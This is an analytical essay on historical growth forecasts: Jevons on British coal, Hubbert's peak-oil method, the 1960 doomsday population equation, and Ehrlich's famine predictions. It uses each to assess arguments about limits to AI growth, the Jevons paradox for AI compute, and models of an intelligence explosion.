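Jevons was right that exponential growth in coal output had to end, and the peak came 48 years after his book, well within the century his forecast covered. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) credits him with foreseeing the fate of British coal, but notes that the peak did less harm than he expected. He had warned that if trade stopped expanding, Britain would suffer "a sore pressure of population and a great exodus". Britain lost its industrial lead, but its people kept getting richer.

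Geology can't be the main reason Britain stopped burning coal. The 25 billion tonnes used since 1850 are less than a third of the 83 billion in the old estimate, though much of the rest may never have been worth mining. British coal use kept rising long after output peaked, reaching a maximum of 221 million tonnes in 1956, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*. Demand then fell. Parliament restricted smoke in 1956, after a smog killed about 4,000 Londoners. The railways stopped using steam engines, and natural gas from the North Sea replaced gas made from coal. Power companies switched to gas in the 1990s, and later to renewables, helped by a price on carbon emissions. The last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024.

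Jevons had devoted a chapter to such substitutes and rejected all of them. He calculated that one large ironworks would need 1,000 windmills, and that replacing coal with wood would take forests two and a half times the size of the United Kingdom. Petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but it cost about £15 a ton and he expected the supply to be small. He considered using windmills to make hydrogen and thought it "just possible" that people would one day collect sunbeams. Renewables produced 44% of Britain's electricity in 2023.

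Jevons concluded that progress would only increase coal's advantage over wind and water power, because windmills and waterwheels were already close to their maximum efficiency, while steam engines could still become about three times as efficient. This was a fair comparison of the machines of 1865, but it left out machines that nobody had built yet. He also thought it absurd that Britain would ever import coal, because factories would move to wherever the coal was. Since 2001, Britain has imported more coal than it has mined.

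An argument that AI must stall because it will run short of some input is weak in the same way if it considers only today's substitutes. But replacing coal took Britain decades. Coal still supplied about 90% of the country's energy in 1950 and almost half in 1970. An industry trying to double its use of an input every year or two could face a long slowdown before a substitute arrives, even if one always arrives eventually.

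### Hubbert's method

M. King Hubbert, an American geologist at Shell, made this kind of forecast more precise. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert 1956), he started from two facts about any fixed stock. Yearly output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under the curve of output over time equals the total ever extracted, Q. With an estimate of Q and a record of past output, he could sketch the rest of the curve.

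American wells had produced about 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956, half of it in the previous 16 years. Hubbert found that if they would produce 150 billion barrels in total, output had to peak in about 1965, since a later peak would leave too little oil for the long decline that follows. A total of 200 billion barrels would delay the peak only to about 1970.

He drew these curves by hand to fit the area. In the usual modern version of the method, cumulative output, C, follows a logistic curve with Q as its ceiling. Yearly output is then rC(1 − C/Q), which peaks when half of the recoverable oil is gone. Solving for time puts the peak ln((Q − C)/C)/r years ahead. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives r as 6% for the American scenarios. With that rate, and with C at 52.5 billion barrels at the start of 1956, the formula gives the following dates.

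| Recoverable total, Q (billion barrels) | Years until the peak | Year of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10.3 | 1966 |
| 200 | 17.2 | 1973 |
| 300 | 25.8 | 1981 |
| 600 | 39.1 | 1995 |

Doubling Q from 150 to 300 billion delays the peak by less than 16 years, and doubling it again adds about 13. For very large Q, each doubling adds 11.6 years, the doubling time of exponential growth at 6%. Jevons had made the same point about coal, writing that half as much coal again would postpone the climax by perhaps one generation. This considerably strengthens the limits argument, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the size of a resource and still be roughly right about the date of the peak. But this holds only while growth stays fast. If the growth rate r is 3% instead of 6%, every interval in the table doubles.

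### The American peak and the second rise

American output peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and the forecast made Hubbert famous. But the date matched his higher estimate of total recoverable oil, not the one he thought most likely. AAPG Explorer reports that he added the extra 50 billion barrels arbitrarily, to allow for better technology.

Hubbert still did much better than his critics. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes his long conflict with Vincent McKelvey, who became director of the US Geological Survey in 1971. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists the rival estimates of Q, including a total of 885 to 1,000 billion barrels implied by McKelvey's reasoning in a 1962 letter. With a total of 1,000 billion barrels, the logistic formula gives a peak in 2004.

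US output fell after 1970, with a pause when Alaskan oil arrived, to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008. Companies then learned to extract oil from shale and similar dense rock by drilling sideways through it and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The United States has now produced more than the 200-billion-barrel total in Hubbert's higher scenario. His world forecast, which assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and predicted a peak in about 2000, failed sooner, because world output was still growing after that date.

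### Why the recoverable total changes

The main weakness of the method is that Q depends on how much of the oil underground companies can recover. Hubbert defined reserves as the oil that companies could produce "by methods now in use", and noted that those methods recovered only about a third of what was underground. If 150 billion barrels was a third, the rocks held about 450 billion. Raising the recovered share to a half would add 75 billion barrels to Q without any new discoveries.

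Price has a similar effect. Oil that costs $60 a barrel to extract doesn't count as recoverable when it sells for $40, but it does when it sells for $80. A high price also encourages companies to explore and to fund research into better methods, and it makes buyers use less. Scarcity therefore tends to increase Q and reduce r, and both changes delay the peak, but the logistic formula treats Q and r as constants.

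Hubbert knew that recovery would improve, but he thought it would improve too slowly to move the peak and would mostly make the decline more gradual. This was about right for the first few decades after 1970. His paper also described Illinois, whose history should have worried him. Oil output there had peaked early in the century and declined for about 25 years. In 1937, companies began a new search with seismographs, which use vibrations to map buried rock, and in 1940 the state reached a second, considerably larger peak. He treated this as a local peculiarity caused by glacial deposits that hid the rock, but the whole country later went through something similar.

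Estimates of how much usable data or computing power AI developers can get are like Q in that they depend on current methods and prices, so they can rise as those change. But American oil production took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak. Someone who said in 1970 that technology would overcome the limit was eventually right, but would have been wrong to predict that it would happen sooner. Forecasts about AI therefore need to estimate how long a limit will last, as well as whether it will move.

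### When efficiency increases total use

Jevons argued that better engines would use up the coal sooner, though many of his critics expected them to make it last longer. In ironmaking, for instance, total coal use is the number of furnaces times the coal burned in each. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and new capital enters the trade. Iron becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. Cheaper iron also stimulates other industries that burn coal.

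Jevons's figures were consistent with his theory that using coal more efficiently increases total coal use. Over about 90 years, the work that an average steam engine got from a given amount of coal had grown roughly tenfold, and coal use had soared. Scottish ironmakers had cut their coal per ton of iron to less than a third of what it had been, and their total coal use had then grown tenfold, so they must have been making over 30 times as much iron. But these figures don't prove his theory, because Britain was building railways at the time and would have wanted far more iron even if its price had not fallen.

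Economists now call the increase in use that follows from better efficiency the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if it is large enough to raise total use of the resource. Whether total use rises depends mainly on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that an engine's only running cost is fuel, and that the price of fuel stays constant. Doubling efficiency halves the cost of each unit of work, so demand for work grows by a factor of 2^ε. Each unit needs half the fuel, so total fuel use changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1).

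| Elasticity, ε | Work done (1 = before) | Fuel used (1 = before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Total fuel use therefore rises only if ε is greater than 1. When there are other costs, the condition is much stricter. If fuel makes up a fifth of the cost, doubling efficiency lowers the price by only 10%. People would then have to double their use just to keep fuel use constant, which requires an elasticity of about 6.6. The paradox is most likely where fuel is most of the cost and a lower price opens up new uses. Jevons mentioned the steam plough. It was then barely competitive with horses, so a modest saving in fuel could have spread it across the country.

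Some of his own examples are exceptions. He thought that most of the coal people saved in household fires, which used up to a third of the coal, would stay in the ground. He also observed that machines on farms did not create new farm jobs to replace the old ones, since land was fixed and farming had little room to expand. British electricity is a more recent exception. Demand has fallen since 2005 and by 2018 was back to a level last seen in 1994, which Carbon Brief attributes to efficiency rules, LED lighting and the move of some heavy industry abroad. People who bought more efficient bulbs evidently didn't want enough extra light to use up the saving.

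### The Jevons paradox and AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was far cheaper to use. Investors worried that AI would need fewer chips, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that this was the Jevons paradox again, and that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient. Others in the industry have since repeated the argument to justify building more data centres.

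Here the resource is computing power and the work is whatever the model produces. Computing power is a large part of the cost of running a model, so total use of it could rise even if ε is not far above 1. Prices have fallen enough to test the idea. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

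Spending on computing rose over the same period. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly servers and data centres, and told investors in February 2026 to expect roughly twice as much that year. By then, large gains in efficiency had not reduced Alphabet's spending on computing, contrary to the fear of January 2025.

This is still weak evidence that efficiency caused the increase. Models also became much more capable, and demand for them might have grown nearly as fast at constant prices, just as railways would have needed iron anyway. The 280-fold fall in price applies to models only as good as GPT-3.5, which few people still want. Many customers now pay for reasoning models, which produce far more tokens for each answer. Capital spending also doesn't measure use, because Alphabet builds data centres for sales it expects in later years,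 for training new models and for running its older services.

A better test would be a sudden price cut for a model that otherwise stays the same. If greater efficiency lets a company cut the price by 80%, customers have to use the model more than five times as much before the company needs more computing power. This test would still miss uses that take years to develop, which Jevons thought mattered a great deal.

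If ε is above 1, more efficient models won't relieve a shortage of electricity for data centres and may bring it on sooner, as Jevons expected with coal. AI output would still grow faster than its use of power. If ε is below 1, companies could end up with more data centres than they need and cut their spending, even while AI kept improving. That cut would look like the slowdown expected under the limits argument, but efficiency would have caused it.

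## The 1960 population equation and forecasts of explosive AI growth

Jevons and Hubbert expected growth to slow as a resource ran down. In November 1960, the journal *Science* published a forecast that world population would instead grow faster and faster until it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to the Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. The forecast relied on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and more ideas support more people. Some forecasts of explosive AI growth use the same loop with machines in place of people.

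### The equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the logistic curve, on which crowding slows growth. They accepted that it fits fruit flies in milk bottles. But people can communicate and form what the paper calls coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, in proportion to N^(1/k). The solution is

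N = C/(T − t)^k

where C and k are constants and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. To find the three numbers, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. Because 0.99 is close to 1, this growth is almost exactly hyperbolic. From 1960, the next doubling would take 34 years, the one after that 17, and the third about 8.

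The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke. The 1960 paper gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and they thought their own position was much better because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. The 4% is measured in years, which makes the extrapolation sound much safer than it was. On their curve, population grows almost tenfold between 1958 and 2020, which is about two-thirds as many doublings as in the previous two millennia.

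### When population left the curve

The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The forecast was wrong by more than its margin of error. Even with T moved 5.5 years later and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020.

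For three decades, though, the formula predicted population very well. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove the prediction unreliable in record time, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds population still above the formula's curve in 1994. On the UN's figures, population fell below the curve in about 1994 or 1995.

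The growth rate had stopped rising much earlier. On the curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, so it should have been 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. It dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but population had grown faster than the formula for about 15 years before that, so it stayed above the forecast for almost 20 more. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025), which analyses growth rates directly, also finds that the pattern reversed about six decades ago. Anyone who checked the forecast against population totals would have thought it sound for about 30 years after the growth rate stopped rising.

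### What the authors proposed

The paper makes fun of both the pessimists, who expected people to starve, and the optimists, who expected technology to keep food production up with population growth. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists about food, since technology had kept up for 100 generations, and concluded that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

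Von Foerster and his coauthors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to halve the birth rate, which meant families with slightly more than two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. They listed proposals, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, but didn't choose among them. MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never dropped the deadpan act, so readers couldn't tell whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before finite resources did.

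The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). So the outcome recommended in the 1960 article happened without a worldwide control mechanism, mostly because couples wanted fewer children. It would be hard to show that the 1960 article contributed to this.

This makes the paper weak evidence for the track-record argument. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its last page describes how to prevent that. A reader in 1960 who dismissed the date and inferred that population growth was about to slow would have been right on both counts, but the failure of earlier prophecies would have been a bad reason to expect the slowdown.

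### Why population growth had sped up

The 1960 paper says little about how a larger population raises its own growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It adds one assumption to the Malthusian model, which is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, whatever the size of the population. Technology, A, then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

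(growth rate of A) = gL

where g is a constant. In the Malthusian model, the population that the land can sustain is proportional to A^(1/α), where α measures how strongly crowding lowers income. If population keeps up with that limit, its growth rate is 1/α times the growth rate of A, and therefore

(growth rate of L) = (g/α)L

This is hyperbolic growth. Malthus's model produces runaway population growth once people are also the source of technology, though they stay poor throughout. The model is usually treated as a reason to expect stagnation.

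Kremer found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the last million years. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the highest population density and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to world population totals, because the regions developed separately for about 10,000 years. But there are only a handful of regions, and they also differed in climate and in wild plants and animals.

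The world totals are weaker evidence than the close fit suggests. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that many figures for ancient population and output are little better than guesses, and that the data can't distinguish a steady acceleration from a few abrupt jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Later fits to population data partly support him. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also find that the hyperbola fits very well for about 290 years of the industrial era, far less than two millennia.

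English records allow a rough check of the steady version. On the 1960 curve, world population rises by 81% between 1250 and 1600. Technology would have to improve by 38% to feed that many more people at the same income if α is 0.54, the value Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England. They found no productivity growth there in those years. England held only a small share of the world's people, so this can't refute Kremer, but it fits Garfinkel's jumps better than it fits a smooth curve.

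### The link that broke

In Kremer's loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output lets more people survive. The demographic transition broke the last link, because families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". People still produced ideas and ideas still raised output, so income per person rose instead of population.

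Population growth therefore did slow, as the limits argument says growth always does, but it slowed because people used the gains for something other than having more children, not because they ran out of food or space. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues suggest that human population could serve as a model for AI, and conclude that general constraints on such systems can prevent a singularity in both. The comparison is weak on the cause of the population slowdown, because AI software has no equivalent of the demographic transition.

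### How AI could close the loop

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argued that AI could restore the missing link by turning money into researchers. If computers can do research, a richer economy can buy more computers and get more ideas, regardless of birth rates. The SSC Podcast version (2019) opens by calling the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

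Two reports for Open Philanthropy developed the argument. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. The model's median projection was that output would become infinite in 2047. He didn't expect that to happen, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than recent steady growth suggests. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, which is about ten times the recent rate and enough to double output every 2.6 years. He found such growth plausible this century if AI can replace human workers widely enough.

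Roodman's date deserves much less weight than the loop. World output grew more slowly after 2000 than in the 1960s, which is what we would expect if the loop had broken in between. Data from before the break may show how an economy behaves while the loop is closed, but we can't use them to predict when AI will close it again, if it does.

AI could close the loop in more than one way. Alexander's version involves the whole economy, including the factories that build the computers. A narrower version involves only software, with AI systems finding ways to run AI more efficiently on existing chips. This version could go faster because it needs no new factories, and most recent models of an "intelligence explosion" are about this kind of loop.

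### Diminishing returns to research

A closed loop speeds up only if each improvement helps research more than it makes the next improvement harder. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual model, which adapts an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For the software loop, A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

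If L stays constant, growth in A slows, because β is positive. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The next table shows three cases with invented values, in which the first doubling of A takes one year.

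| λ − β | Years for three doublings | Years for ten doublings | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | Doubles every year |
| −0.2 | 3.5 | 20.2 | Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last |

After three doublings, when efficiency has already risen eightfold, the cases differ by less than a year, which the noise in measurements of AI progress could easily hide. Ord warns that these models are so sensitive near the borderline, and measurements so rough, that observers will find it extremely hard to tell which path they are on.

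Evidence on β from other fields is mixed. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Although this figure is often cited as evidence against an intelligence explosion, the increase was spread over roughly 21 doublings, so each needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If every doubling also doubled the work that AI researchers could do, the supply of labour would grow much faster than the need for it. The paper found much steeper diminishing returns for the American economy as a whole, so the same feedback loop could speed up in chip design but slow down elsewhere.

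An early model, from Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), leaves out diminishing returns. Kendiukhov assumed that AI ability doubles every 18 months while people design it, and that AI takes over the design work when it matches human ability, which he set for illustration at 100 times the 2020 level. From then on, the growth rate of AI ability is proportional to that ability. Under these assumptions, AI takes over the design work after 10 years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later.

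A tenfold error in the human level moves the forecast date by less than five years. Hubbert's date for peak oil was similarly insensitive to the amount of oil. The assumption about the growth rate matters far more. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of ability, growth still accelerates but never becomes infinite. He points out that the current growth trend is compatible with any of the possible rules, so it can't show which would apply. However, he thinks the later pattern might already be visible if AI began to speed up its own development before it matched human ability.

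### Work that AI can't speed up

Even with mild diminishing returns, the parts of the work that AI speeds up least could limit overall progress. Suppose that developing a new model takes 12 months, with seven spent on coding, planning and analysis and five spent waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole project takes 5.7 months and progress roughly doubles. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take five months.

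The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. Explosive growth in Davidson's sense requires construction, transport, medical trials and much else to speed up along with research, unless people can do without more of them. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work implies that a task holds back growth only if output can't expand without it.

The main reply to this objection is that the slow part can get shorter too. Ord discusses a model by Daniel Eth and Davidson in which AI systems speed up the training of their successors. In the example, halving the five months as well would bring the project down to 3.2 months. But neither Eth and Davidson nor Ord expects training time to shrink forever.

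### Where the hyperbola stops applying

Ord's main contribution is to account for the time each cycle of AI improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Somebody has to design, train and deploy the next system before an improvement can be used, but the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI could use each gain at once. The generation time might be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips.

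If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period. Each cycle increases ability by a finite amount, so ability can't become infinite by a given date, however large the increases are. Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total, and ability increases without bound over those cycles.

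He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, instead of infinitely fast, and 512 times as fast after five. The minimum removes the singularity, but growth over those five years would still be explosive.

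Generation time also limits human population growth. The Week reports that demographers objected to the 1960 paper because population can't double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. That is true, but the formula doesn't reach such a pace until 2025, at about 120 billion people. A more realistic limit applies much sooner. If every couple raised six children to adulthood, with mothers aged 25 on average, population would triple every 25 years, or grow by 4.4% a year. The formula passes that rate in about 2004, when it gives 8.2 billion people. If growth had continued at 4.4% from there, it would have been exponential rather than hyperbolic, but population would still have reached about 22 billion by 13 November 2026, almost three times its present size.

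Ord thinks AI could follow a similar path. Progress starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI takes over more of the work. The hyperbola describes only this accelerating stretch. When generation times can't fall any further, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could be the best possible intelligence or something much lower, such as the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow.

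We learn little about whether AI will be transformative by showing that a hyperbolic forecast must fail before its date. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Signs that AI research is speeding itself up

AI already contributes to AI research. Ord lists systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and for multiplying matrices in 2022, and by 2026 AI was helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. They show that machines can now produce ideas, which is one step in the loop, but they don't show how much this speeds up research.

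The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to whether AI is speeding up its own development. If coding took 40% of the time needed to develop a model and AI did all of it instantly, development would be about 1.7 times as fast. Faster progress on capability tests is also ambiguous. Epoch's finding that capabilities have accelerated fits such a feedback loop, but Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which people could have developed without much help from AI. Spending on computing power also rose. To isolate the loop's effect, a laboratory would have to compare its researchers' progress with and without AI assistance while holding computing power constant.

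The choice of measure is also a problem. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, could in principle become infinite without much else changing. Ord explains that this would mean only that the AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at creative work. Growth can also speed up without being hyperbolic. If some measure of ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite.

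Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, though increasing returns would be some evidence for one. He suggests that regulators require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These figures could show earlier than test scores whether an explosion is becoming more or less likely. Similarly, world population stayed ahead of the 1960 curve until the mid-1990s, but birth rates had shown long before then that the feedback loop had broken.

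## Ehrlich's famine forecast and the wager on metal prices

Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed in 1960 that farmers would keep feeding a growing population. Eight years later Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted that farmers would fail to do so within a decade. He and his wife Anne wrote the first draft of *The Population Bomb* from his lecture notes in about three weeks, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He then promoted the book in about 20 appearances on *The Tonight Show*, according to *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, a Faster, Please! essay that also imagines Eliezer Yudkowsky warning about AI on today's version of the programme.

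### Predictions and scenarios

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He estimated that at least 3.5 million people, mostly children, would starve in 1968, and called this "a mere handful" compared with the numbers that would starve a decade or so later.

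Ehrlich's reasoning began with population growth in developing countries, where the number of people was doubling every 20 to 35 years. About 40% of them were under 15, so a large wave of births was coming. Food production in these countries had stopped keeping up with population growth in about 1958, and bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 then wiped out the gains of the previous ten years. Like Malthus, Ehrlich thought that only fewer births or more deaths could end the growth.

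His most testable claims were about India, which received nine million tons of American wheat in 1966, a quarter of the US crop. An Indian diplomat hoped the country would feed itself by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy and wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would manage it by then, "if ever". He quoted Raymond Ewell, who didn't see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, and Louis Bean, who thought the current grain harvest of about 93 to 95 million tons was a maximum. Bean gave odds of two to one that harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

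The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich labelled possibilities, not predictions. In the first, Chinese nuclear weapons kill more than 100 million Americans. The second ends in a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he called cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve. Critics often quote such scenarios as if they were forecasts. RealClearMarkets, for instance, lists the starvation of 65 million Americans in the 1980s among his failed predictions, but that figure comes from an imaginary history he wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970.

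The distinction is only a limited defense of Ehrlich, because all three scenarios included the famines and he presented them as certain. He challenged readers to write a more optimistic scenario than the third. In the revised edition of 1971, he extended the period of mass starvation to include the 1980s and predicted that at least ten million people would starve to death in each year of the 1970s. He also told CBS that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. Retro Report dates that interview to 1979 and RealClearMarkets to 1970, but the deadline has passed on either date.

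### What happened to food and famine

The death rate is the cleanest test of the forecast because it doesn't depend on a definition of starvation. It fell from 13 per thousand people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*. The world's population has more than doubled since the book came out, while calories per person have risen by 24%, according to the same article.

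Famines became rarer too. Our World in Data estimates that famines killed roughly 17 million people in the 1960s, mostly in China after the Great Leap Forward, then 3 to 4 million in the 1970s and 1 to 2 million in the 1980s. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Ehrlich's, because he also counted malnourished children who died of disease in years without a famine. In 2009 he suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That is 5 to 7 million a year, a terrible toll, but he had forecast one many times worse. As a share of the world's population, 5 to 7 million deaths a year is between one and one and a half times his own estimate for 1968.

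The famines that did occur mostly had causes other than a worldwide lack of food. War and government policy caused much of the starvation in Cambodia in the late 1970s and in Ethiopia in 1983–85. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, even though the economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that it had more grain per person that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Floods had put farm labourers out of work just as the price of rice soared, so they couldn't afford the available food.

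### How Indian farmers doubled the wheat harvest

The new crops of the Green Revolution solved a problem with fertiliser. Wheat needs nitrogen to grow, and factories can make nitrogen fertiliser from air and natural gas. But traditional wheat is tall, and when farmers gave it a lot of nitrogen, the ears of grain grew so heavy that the long stalks fell over before the harvest.

Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, crossed local wheat with a Japanese dwarf variety. The short, stiff stalks could hold up heavier ears, and the plant put more of its growth into grain and less into straw. Borlaug also grew alternate generations at two sites with different day lengths, which produced wheat that could grow in many parts of the world. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a dwarf rice bred on the same principle.

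These plants did much better than the old ones only if they got fertiliser and water at the right times. Farmers in Punjab and neighbouring areas therefore drilled wells and bought pumps. Some of the new varieties also ripened sooner, so farmers with irrigation could fit in a second crop. The Indian government imported 18,000 tons of Mexican seed in 1966, subsidised fertiliser and guaranteed farmers a minimum price for their grain. India's agriculture ministry recorded the following harvests.

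| Crop year | Indian wheat (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 12.3 |
| 1966–67 (drought) | 11.4 |
| 1967–68 | 16.5 |
| 1970–71 | 23.8 |
| 1980–81 | 36.3 |

India's grain harvest was 94 million tonnes in 1968–69, within Bean's range, and rose to 99 million and 108 million in the next two years. Ewell was nearly right about population, which grew by about 175 million between 1967 and 1980. He was wrong that India could not feed the extra people, although many Indians remained malnourished. The country still had to import a lot of grain after droughts in the early 1970s, but by the end of the decade it needed hardly any imports.

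Ehrlich knew about the new seeds when he wrote the book. In 1968 he called them a hopeful sign, and in 1971 he wrote that they could gain "only a decade or two" at best. Borlaug was not much more optimistic. In his 1970 Nobel lecture he said the Green Revolution could provide enough food for about three decades, and that people had to slow population growth in that time.

Ehrlich's larger mistake was about what birth rates would do in the time gained. He noted that they had fallen in rich countries and in Taiwan and South Korea, but thought it would be foolish to expect the same in the rest of Asia, Africa or Latin America. He compared people encouraged by falling birth rates to someone who takes a slightly milder day in December as a sign of spring. But the demographic transition eventually reached most countries in those regions too.

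### Simon's argument and the terms of the bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that population growth would make resources cheaper in the long run. He argued that when a resource such as copper becomes scarce and its price rises, people use less of it, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle (Pooley and Tupy, 2020, *Luck or insight?*). Telephone companies, for example, replaced much of their copper cable with glass fibre. Simon thought the new mines and inventions would outlast the shortage, so the price would end up lower than it was before.

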